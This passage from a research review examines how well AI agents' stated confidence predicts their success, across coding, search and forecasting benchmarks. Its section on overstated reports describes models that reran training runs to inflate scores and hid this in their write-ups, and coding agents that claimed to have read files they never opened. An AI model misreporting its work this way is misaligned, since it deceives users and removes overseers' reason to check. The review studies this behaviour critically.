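Claude's average estimate was 17% when the judge had read three quarters of the work, and 61% when the judge saw only the task, the code and the finished patch. The difference may come from what each judge read, since dead ends in debugging and tidy finished patches are both common whether or not the fix works. The prompts may also have contributed, because the one used during the work included an instruction to consider signs of confusion.

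### When the agent itself makes the prediction

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to estimate their own chances of success as they worked. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, and after every call it stated how likely it was to eventually succeed. The prompt stated that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

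All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on a task, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with a task. AUROC was significantly higher after the work than after the first tool call for four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

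The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the work and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which separated these tasks from the others. It then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, until the two groups overlapped again. Several Sonnet models' AUROC improved significantly when the researchers asked for one more estimate after submission, so these models still had some of the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

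Confidence therefore rose during the work in these Sonnet models and fell in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The models, tasks and judges all differed. An agent reporting on its own progress may see each completed step as a success, while an outside reader told to look for confusion will find some. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports a third pattern in eight models acting as embodied agents, which work through a real or simulated body. They first expected almost complete success, then gradually lowered their forecasts towards the actual result. For all eight, the assessment after the work was more accurate than the forecast before it. But they also became more confident in these assessments, and their ECE was still between 0.09 and 0.35.

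The slight advantage of early estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study therefore does not generalize. Overconfidence, however, appeared in all three studies.

### A general lowering and a gain in discrimination

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, judges told to look for bugs had a lower ECE for every model than ordinary judges that made their estimates before or after the work. The lower ECE could mean that the bug-hunting judges found real flaws, or only that they lowered every estimate, as with the second pass that Mei and colleagues tried on chains of thought.

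Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for patches that passed and patches that failed. A general lowering would affect both groups equally, so any extra fall for the failed patches is a gain in discrimination.

| Average fall in the estimate, in percentage points | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Patches that failed | 12 | 18 | 16 |
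| Extra fall on failed patches | 1 | 13 | 8 |
| p-value for the extra fall | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the effect was almost entirely a general lowering of confidence. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell further on failed patches, and this additional drop made up half of Claude's total fall on those patches and almost three quarters of Gemini's. AUROC rose for both models, but neither result is statistically significant by itself, so better discrimination is plausible but not established.

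One case shows a real gain from looking for bugs. A patch meant to make a book catalogue return an additional identifier failed. The ordinary judge had given it an 85% chance of working because it looked like a sensible one-line addition. The judge looking for bugs gave it 25%, after tracing the data further and finding that a later function would drop the new field.

When told to find faults, the judge used 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, and the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra checking and not from the instruction. A comparison with an ordinary review of the same length would help to separate the two.

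When a prompt only lowers a model's estimates overall, recalibration can do the same more easily, by fitting a curve that converts the stated figures into observed success rates. This reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary estimates to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But an estimate of 35% for every patch would have an even lower ECE, so the recalibrated estimates had not become more useful. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports the same limit on two sets of programming problems. Recalibration greatly improved the Brier score, but the resulting probabilities were hardly better than giving the benchmark's overall pass rate every time.

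### Accepting and declining paid work

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. It received the result each time, and its earlier contracts stayed in its input. Half the contracts were for tasks the model could solve.

If a model accepts a share $a_s$ of the contracts it can solve and a share $a_f$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

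$$\tfrac{1}{2}a_s - \tfrac{1}{2}a_f.$$

An agent therefore earns nothing by accepting everything or by declining everything. An agent's profit is half the difference between the two acceptance rates, just as self-knowledge in abstention appears as a difference between two refusal rates.

The models responded differently to failure. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made about zero profit. Every model still predicted success more than half the time after repeated failures.

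Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, so it had not become better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. It could already do this to some extent, but it didn't use that ability when it accepted nearly every contract. Once it became more selective, it declined more of the contracts it would have failed than of those it could have completed.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions mostly followed a consistent cut-off in their stated confidence. By contrast, the small Qwen2.5 models studied by Ghosh and colleagues often passed on questions after stating 90% confidence or more. In the contract experiment, the models gave their estimate and decision in the same reply, which may have made the two more consistent. The larger models made bad decisions mainly because their estimates were too high.

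The experiment can't show how well a model knows its own particular limits. To give every model the same contracts, the researchers used tasks that either all or none of the models they had tested by then could solve. A model could therefore do well just by recognising which tasks are hard for all models. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same doubt about P(IK). The researchers also had to turn reasoning off, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before deciding whether to accept it.

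### Search and code execution in a small model

Different tools may affect an agent's confidence in different ways. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a very small model. The model answered factual questions with and without a search tool, and mathematics problems with and without a tool that runs Python code. The researchers tested each tool in two setups. In the first they only changed the prompt, and in the second they also trained the model to use the tool by reinforcement learning.

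They measured average confidence on the questions that the model got wrong in all three settings:

| Questions | Tool | Setting | Accuracy | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (facts) | Search | No tool | 15.5% | 0.879 |
| | | Prompt only | 34.3% | 0.901 |
| | | Trained | 43.1% | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | No tool | 18.7% | 0.859 |
| | | Prompt only | 22.4% | 0.911 |
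| | | Trained | 27.4% | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 | Code | No tool | 63.4% | 0.971 |
| | | Prompt only | 48.6% | 0.913 |
| | | Trained | 77.0% | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code execution made it less confident. The result on MATH-500 also held on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of tool, because a search engine returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while a program gives definite feedback. Their explanation is plausible to some extent, since a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something.

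The pilot can't confirm this explanation because the model used search only for facts and code only for mathematics, so the difference could come from the questions rather than the tools. A better test would let the same model use either tool on the same questions. For example, the model could look up a country's population density or calculate it from a table of populations and areas.

Training also complicates the comparison, because the largest changes in confidence are between an untrained model and one that had learned to use the tool. On NQ, adding search by prompt alone raised confidence by only 0.022, about a third of the total increase. On MATH-500, the prompt alone lowered confidence by 0.058, out of a total fall of 0.081. But it also reduced accuracy by almost 15 percentage points, which suggests that the untrained model used the tool badly, so its lower confidence may partly reflect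 failed programs.

The measure has the same weakness as the one Mei and colleagues used for wrong answers. Confidence in wrong answers can rise just because search makes the model right more often overall. The mathematics result is harder to explain this way, since training raised accuracy while confidence in wrong answers fell. But that confidence was still 0.89, so code execution did little to help the model detect its mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents for better calibration.

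### When random numbers predict failure

When an agent states its confidence at every step, researchers have to combine those confidences into a single prediction for the run. Matsnev tried several ways of combining them with GPT-5.1 on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and copies of real websites (REAL). On the household tasks, multiplying the confidences gave an AUROC of at least 0.90, which looks like excellent self-knowledge.

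To check this, Matsnev replaced every confidence with a random number between 0 and 1 and multiplied those. Another check ignored confidence altogether and scored each run by 1 divided by its number of steps. The ranges cover three ways of prompting the agent:

| AUROC for predicting success | Household tasks | Shopping | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the agent's confidences | 0.90–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.66 |
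| Product of random numbers | 0.92–0.94 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.96–0.99 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.38–0.53 |

The random numbers did about as well as the real confidences on the household tasks because failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers gives a lower score. The product of $T$ such numbers averages $1/2^T$, about 0.001 for ten steps and about one in a billion for thirty. If an agent stops when it reaches its goal and otherwise continues until it runs out of steps, the length of the run is almost enough to predict the outcome.

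Matsnev's written formula takes the $T$-th root of the product, which would remove most of this effect, but the published results fit only the plain product. With the basic prompt, the agent succeeded in 57.5% of the household tasks and the random scores had an ECE of 0.565, so the average random score must have been close to zero. With the root, random scores would average between 0.37 and 0.5.

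Run length can be a useful warning sign for an operator, but counting steps doesn't require self-knowledge, so confidence matters here only if it improves a prediction based on run length. On the household tasks, adding confidence made the prediction worse than run length alone under all three prompts. On the shopping tasks, it raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05.

Matsnev's study was mainly designed to test whether agents notice incomplete requests. Half the tasks in this part lacked a necessary detail, which the agent could ask for. Agents usually did better when they rated the completeness of the request separately from their confidence in their next action. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete requests with the separate rating, up from 30% with a single confidence figure. GPT-5.1 asked about only 11% of them even with the separate rating. Most of its questions were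 about complete requests, so it did worse on these tasks than if it had asked at random.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Like run length, task difficulty can make an agent's confidence look more informative than it is. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and succeeds nine times, then makes ten attempts at a hard one and succeeds once. It states 90% confidence in every attempt at the easy task and 10% in every attempt at the hard one. Across all twenty attempts, its confidence is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. But within each task, its confidence is the same for every attempt, so it can't be used to tell which attempts will succeed.

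Hathidara therefore has an agent attempt each task several times and compares only attempts at the same task, at the same step. With $c_{i,t}$ for the confidence at step $t$ of attempt $i$, and $Y_i = 1$ if that attempt succeeds, this measure is

$$P(c_{i,t} > c_{j,t} \mid Y_i = 1,\; Y_j = 0,\; \text{same task}),$$

with ties counting half. Difficulty can't affect the result because the task is the same, and neither can run length because the step number is the same. Anything above 0.5 shows that the agent can tell a promising attempt from a failing one.

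On household tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, was much better at ranking tasks against each other than at ranking attempts at the same task. In the first three steps, before any extra training, its AUROC was 0.83 between tasks but only 0.61 within a task. The second figure rests on just 20 tasks, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.70. At the first step, its estimates did not separate easy tasks from hard ones either, as its most likely output was exactly 50% for all 64 tasks tested.

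Run length had a large effect here too. About 20% of the attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran much longer. Over all steps, a predictor that used only the step number did better than the agent's confidence. Over the first three steps, that predictor was no better than chance.

Hathidara then trained the agent to predict whether it would eventually succeed. On the household tasks, the agent became better at telling early on which steps belonged to runs that would succeed, but not detectably better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. In a set of text adventure games, it did get better at distinguishing attempts at the same task, but only in the first few steps.

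This also limits what Kaddour and colleagues' results can show about self-knowledge. They had only one attempt per task, so they couldn't separate the judge's assessment of the task from its assessment of the patch. An estimate made before the work can reflect only the task's difficulty and the model's general ability. If those account for most of the predictable variation, reading the patch would add little, even for a judge that isn't misled by it.

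### Reports that overstate the work

Users of an agent often see only a written report, without a probability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which this report was misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for running time, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

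Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten independent runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method is useless. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect and drew on existing work.

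This differs from the overconfidence in the programming studies, because the models had the relevant information. In their transcripts, both recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The reasoning models that noticed missing information in a question but answered anyway had a similar gap between their reasoning and their final output. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or inconsistent. In any case, a better sense of what had worked would not have been enough to make the reports accurate.

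Newer models had the same problem in a different form. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on the human one, which was probably in its training data, but its report did not mention the source.

These are only a few runs on one research problem, but a larger study found similar behaviour in routine work. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on reviewing sets of files and compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs with such false claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. Skipping files probably caused most of those misses, but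 the false claims removed the user's reason to check. An agent doesn't have to estimate whether it opened a file, as it does the chance that a patch works, because its trajectory records what it opened. A program can therefore check this part of the report without relying on the agent's confidence.

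## Benchmark results for searching agents and current models

Some benchmarks ask for a confidence with every answer, which lets researchers compare many models' calibration on the same questions. Most of those for web-searching agents follow BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its question writers start from a short fact and combine several clues into a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Chinese web. One of its 289 questions asks for a television drama in which the second female lead entered show business in 1993, the first female lead's husband comes from Huzhou, and the male lead performed at a televised New Year gala six years later.

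The agent finishes with a short answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A grading model compares the answer with the correct one and records the confidence. If the agent gave no confidence, the grading model is instructed to enter 100, which can make the agent look overconfident.

BrowseComp-ZH reports the ECE with five bins. Some other benchmarks square the gaps before averaging them, and then take the square root:

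$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Large gaps count for more in this root-mean-square (RMS) error, so with the same bins it is never smaller than the ECE. Neither measure can be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. Most results tables leave out average confidence, but this gives an upper limit for it:

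$$\text{average confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{calibration error}.$$

A model that is about equally overconfident in every bin comes close to the limit. The error alone doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. The BrowseComp-style results tables also don't include AUROC.

### Search and DeepSeek's calibration error

The first three columns below come from BrowseComp-ZH, and the last is the upper limit just described.

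| System | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no search | 23.2% | 59% | 82% |
| DeepSeek "Deep Think", with search | 7.6% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no search | 8.7% | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek standard mode, with search | 4.8% | 66% | 71% |
| Doubao standard mode, with search | 18.7% | 37% | 56% |
| Doubao "Deep Search" | 26.0% | 61% | 87% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 42.9% | 9% | 52% |

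Zhou, Leon and colleagues conclude that search increases calibration error, and give DeepSeek-R1 as their example. With search, its calibration error rose from 59% to 65%, but its accuracy fell by almost 16 points, from 67 right answers to 22. If R1 was overconfident throughout, both with and without search, then search lowered its average confidence by about 10 points, which was not enough to match the fall in accuracy.

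DeepSeek's standard mode, which presumably ran V3, is a counterexample in the same table because its error was lower with search. Neither pair isolates the effect of search. The researchers told the models without search to answer from their own knowledge instead of refusing, but they tested search by having people type the questions into the companies' search products, which the companies train further. DeepSeek's product searched only once before answering. The researchers suspect that unreliable pages overrode what R1 already knew.

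OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, had by far the lowest calibration error. Repeated searching alone doesn't ensure good calibration, though. Doubao's more thorough mode was more accurate than its standard mode but had a calibration error 24 points higher.

### A better search engine over the same documents

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so they could change the search engine and leave everything else the same. For each of 830 BrowseComp questions, the collection contains evidence that people had checked and many misleading documents. The researchers compared BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. Given whole questions as queries, BM25 placed 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top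 five results, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed 14.5%.

The study's main results give calibration errors with both engines for nine models, and the table shows seven of them. These are RMS errors.

| Model | Accuracy, BM25 → neural | Calibration error, BM25 → neural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0% → 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6% → 16.8% |
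| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 44.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% → 42.9% | 46.5% → 40.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% → 10.4% | 57.4% → 59.8% |

The better engine raised accuracy for all nine models. It lowered calibration error for seven but raised it for o3 and Qwen3-32B. If Qwen3-32B was consistently overconfident with both engines, its average confidence probably rose slightly more than its accuracy. The change in o3 is harder to interpret because its average confidence with the neural engine could have been anywhere from 47% to 80%, so it may have been overconfident or underconfident.

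In the other seven models, the error fell by less than accuracy rose. The better documents therefore probably made these models more confident as well as more accurate, so the lower errors are not evidence of better self-knowledge. This is clearer in another test, where the researchers also let GPT-4.1 open whole documents instead of reading only the first 512 tokens. Its accuracy rose by 8 points, but its calibration error barely changed (54.7% to 54.3%).

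GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave it all the evidence, so most of its mistakes with BM25 came from documents it had not found. Its calibration error of 69% means it was usually very confident without those documents. GPT-5 was much better calibrated with either engine, and calibration differed far more between the two models than between the engines.

Chen and colleagues also report that calibration error tends to fall as reasoning effort increases. That holds for the smaller gpt-oss model, whose error with the neural engine fell from 36.3% at low effort to 27.8% at high effort. The larger model's error hardly changed with the neural engine, and with BM25 it rose from 43.6% to 46.5%, although accuracy tripled.

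### Equal accuracy and different confidence

In *K-BROWSECOMP*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 300 questions about Korea, allowing ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 45.67%, but had an ECE of 31.86%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was better calibrated, with an ECE of 17.72%, although it answered only 30.00% of the questions correctly.

Two other models were almost exactly as accurate as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so accuracy can't explain the differences in their errors:

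| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.00% | 17.72% | 48% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.67% | 27.07% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.67% | 37.88% | 69% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average confidence was closer to its overall success rate than GPT-5.5's was. It may or may not have been better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. K-EXAONE, a Korean model that answered only 10.33% of the questions correctly, also had a lower ECE than GPT-5.5 (24.09%), so a low ECE is not enough reason to choose a model.

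### Search effort as a warning sign

GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when its answer was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. Nine of the ten models with usable results searched more on questions they got wrong, though one of them by only 0.1 searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.8 searches on wrong answers. The limit was ten, so it used every search in at least 80% of those cases.

A long and fruitless search is evidence that the agent doesn't have the answer, so its confidence should fall as its searches run out. An operator could also treat a high number of searches as a warning, without needing the agent to state its confidence. But like the length of a run on household tasks, the number may show only that a question is hard. SK Telecom's A.X-4.0 even averaged more searches on right answers (2.4) than on wrong ones (1.4), because it often accepted a plausible snippet too early. With this model,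 an operator who treated many searches as a warning would place more trust in the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

Raising the search limit did not reliably fix the errors either. When Lee and colleagues doubled it for two models on 100 questions, accuracy fell by 1 point for one and rose by 4 points for the other. In many failed runs, the agent had already found relevant pages but settled on a candidate that matched some of the clues, then searched only for confirmation. Such searches may raise confidence in a wrong answer, as in the pilot study by Xuan and colleagues.

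A program that uses more of the trajectory can do better than a simple count. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, combined many features of an agent's whole run in a simple statistical model. It outperformed strong baselines in calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. This shows that trajectories contain useful signs of failure, but not that the agents themselves use them.

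### Wrong answers and non-answers

Lee and colleagues gave 60 of their questions to four native Korean speakers, who had 30 minutes per question and could use search engines but not language models. The last three columns of the table use the scoring rule from the first section, which subtracts $c$ points for each wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 2 |
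|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 7 | 44 | 9 | 2 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 24 | 10 | 26 | 2 | −22 |

GPT-5.5 found almost three times as many right answers as people did. But when it didn't find the right answer, it gave a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 14% for people. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one, the two did equally well, and if the penalty is larger, people did better.

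This doesn't show that people know their limits better. All 44 times people gave no answer, they had run out of time, and someone still searching after 30 minutes may not have judged the question unanswerable. When people did answer, they were right 56% of the time, only slightly more than GPT-5.5's 52%. Half the questions also came from a separate set that the researchers had selected because two other models failed on them, which probably put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage.

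### Confidence that is too high but ranks answers well

Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, measured the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp questions within narrow bands of stated confidence, which an overall calibration error does not show. Both models were badly overconfident. In the band from 90% to 94%, the better model was right only 53% of the time. However, accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%.

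The researchers used this pattern to decide when an agent should try again. They chose a confidence threshold using a separate set of questions. If the confidence in an answer fell below it, the agent started from scratch, up to ten attempts in total. If no attempt reached the threshold, the program returned the answer with the highest confidence.

| BrowseComp accuracy | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
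|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 29.5% |
| Most common answer of ten attempts | 47.5% | 36.7% |
| Retry until confident | 52.1% | 41.3% |
| At least one of ten attempts right | 70.3% | 68.6% |

The retry method needed only 3.8 attempts per question for gpt-oss-120b and 5.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Its results are also evidence that confidence separated right from wrong attempts at the same question, which the coding studies could not test with one attempt per task. If confidence had reflected only the question's difficulty, choosing between attempts by confidence would have been no better than choosing at random, and accuracy for gpt-oss-120b would have stayed at about 34% instead of rising by 18 points. The separation was imperfect, because accuracy reached only about 52% even though the agent found the right answer at least once in ten attempts on 70% of the questions.

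The prompt may have made this easier. It told the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. An agent whose search had failed therefore had to guess, and could indicate the failure only by stating low confidence. Ou and colleagues also note that they tested only web-search tasks and did not compare stated confidence with other measures.

### Agents that are not confident enough

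Some newer agents understate their confidence. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, describes tests in which models rated their confidence after working on questions that required reasoning and web search. Older models such as GPT-4 Turbo were overconfident at every level. Recent Claude models and GPT-5.4 were underconfident, and GPT-5.4 stated about 25% confidence when its actual chance of success was 75%. Kirgis suspects that the developer overcorrected for earlier overconfidence. An operator who discarded every answer with a stated confidence below 50% would lose many correct ones.

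*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the larger study behind these tests, compares 15 models released between 2024 and 2026. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing and other tools. In some of the newest models, discrimination on GAIA got worse. Developers had apparently brought overall confidence closer to the success rate without making confidence better at predicting which GAIA tasks would fail.

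The study also found that faulty benchmarks make agents look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and reports 95% confidence is marked as confidently wrong. Other researchers had identified errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark. Almost every agent was better calibrated on the remaining 26 tasks than on all 50.

### Humanity's Last Exam

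Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Its developers removed questions that a web search could easily answer, so the exam mainly tests a model's confidence in what it knows or can work out.

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined an early improvement on this test. OpenAI's o1 was right 8% of the time with an average confidence of 93%, and had an RMS error of 83%. The newer o3 was right 20% of the time with an average confidence of 55%, and its error was 34%. But when the researchers replaced o3's confidence figures with random numbers, the error was almost the same, at 36%. They found no clear relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy. The model had mostly become less confident overall, which lowers the error on any test where models usually fail.

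They then gave o3 simple mathematics problems, on which it was underconfident, with 97% of its answers right and an average confidence of 84%. Asking it to explain its confidence raised the average to 90%, although it never gave the explanation. Between the two tests, o3's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points and its confidence by only 29. A model whose confidence changes too little with difficulty will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This may be one reason Kirgis's results for newer agents differ from those on Humanity's Last Exam.

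Calibration errors are still large in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* table, where the most accurate model, at 54.8%, has an error of 39%. In August 2025, the leader in Scale AI's table had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. Top accuracy has since more than doubled, while the corresponding calibration error has fallen by about a fifth.

Two models in the current table have almost the same accuracy but very different calibration errors: one has 46.50% accuracy and a 20% error, and the other has 46.44% accuracy and a 51% error. A model with 46.44% accuracy could get a 51% error by stating 97% confidence every time. The *Humanity's Last Exam* page on Kris Yotam's wiki reproduces Scale's figures from February 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 45.9% accuracy and a 50% error, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% accuracy and a 46% error.

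Part of the error comes from the test. According to the same wiki page, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the test's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The calculation also seems to have a small fault. In the 2025 results, the errors for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini are about two points lower than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is impossible under the RMS formula, so the program may have left some answers out. BrowseComp-Plus calculates its errors in the same way, so limits on average confidence derived from its figures may also be slightly too low.

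Developers' own documents add little to these tables, since those that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed leave calibration out.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and lets models decline to answer. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. This is the scoring rule used above with $c = 1$. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

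$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it must get about 12% wrong. The table shows the same calculation for two earlier models, using the spring 2026 figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and a later edition of it.

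| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1, but the share of partial answers and non-answers stayed the same. Most of the improvement in net score therefore came from answering more questions correctly, not from declining more often. The comparison is approximate because version 1.1 of the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy. When Fable 5.2 didn't give a right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time.

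Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Their net scores are below the top three, so they can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. They may know less than Fable 5.2, or they may have declined some questions they could have answered. The hallucination rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it leaves out needless refusals. On the older question set, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined almost everything.

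A model may also refuse a question for reasons unrelated to its knowledge, so a refusal isn't always an admission of ignorance. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam because of Anthropic's safety policies. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was 93% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

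### Probabilities about events

A model can be good at estimating the probability of world events and still be bad at recognising its own errors. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people and bots assign probabilities to questions before anyone knows the outcome. Ben Wilson's December 2026 comparison of the two is evidence that bots can now do this well.

Forecasting an 80% chance that something will happen also means giving 80% confidence to the answer "yes", so good forecasts show that models can attach sensible probabilities to some answers. But much of the uncertainty comes from the event itself, and every forecaster shares it. A model can use polls, news and the fate of similar governments to estimate how likely a government is to fall, without any information about its own weaknesses.

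When the answer already exists, the right confidence depends on the model. If two agents research the same question and one finds the correct page while the other settles on the wrong television drama, only the first should be very confident. The second agent can't look up how often it makes this mistake, and the misreading that produced its answer may also make the answer seem well supported.

Even in forecasting, an agent can give a probability that doesn't match its own research. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the worst predictions by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. In one that FutureSearch describes, about election turnout, the agent's research led to the right conclusion, but its final probability was much too low.

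## Experiments that train or probe for confidence

Most models in the experiments so far stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. The network may contain no information about which of its answers are wrong, or it may contain that information but not use it when stating its confidence. To find out which, researchers look for the information in the network's activations, or train the model to state confidence that better matches its accuracy and measure how much it improves.

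Confidence can improve in three ways. Rescaling changes the confidence scores without changing their order, so ECE can fall while AUROC stays the same. Better discrimination raises AUROC. Transfer means that an improvement holds on questions unlike those used in training. Improved discrimination that transfers is the best evidence of unexpressed self-knowledge. For example, training on mathematics can't teach a model which trivia it has learned, so if the model's confidence then ranks trivia answers better, the improvement probably comes from information the network already had.

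### Reading correctness from activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed six reasoning models on mathematics and logic problems. A long chain of thought usually contains several intermediate answers, so they cut it wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each intermediate answer right or wrong. The researchers then trained a probe to predict the label from the activations $h$ at the end of each piece. In its simplest form the probe is

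$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

On new problems from the same set, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME. ECE was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and problem set. When the researchers stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough, the models used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. The models had therefore kept reasoning after their activations indicated a correct answer.

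Ranking transferred better than calibration. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers as well as one trained on AIME (AUROC 0.81 against 0.80), but its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe. Ranking didn't always transfer either, since a probe trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

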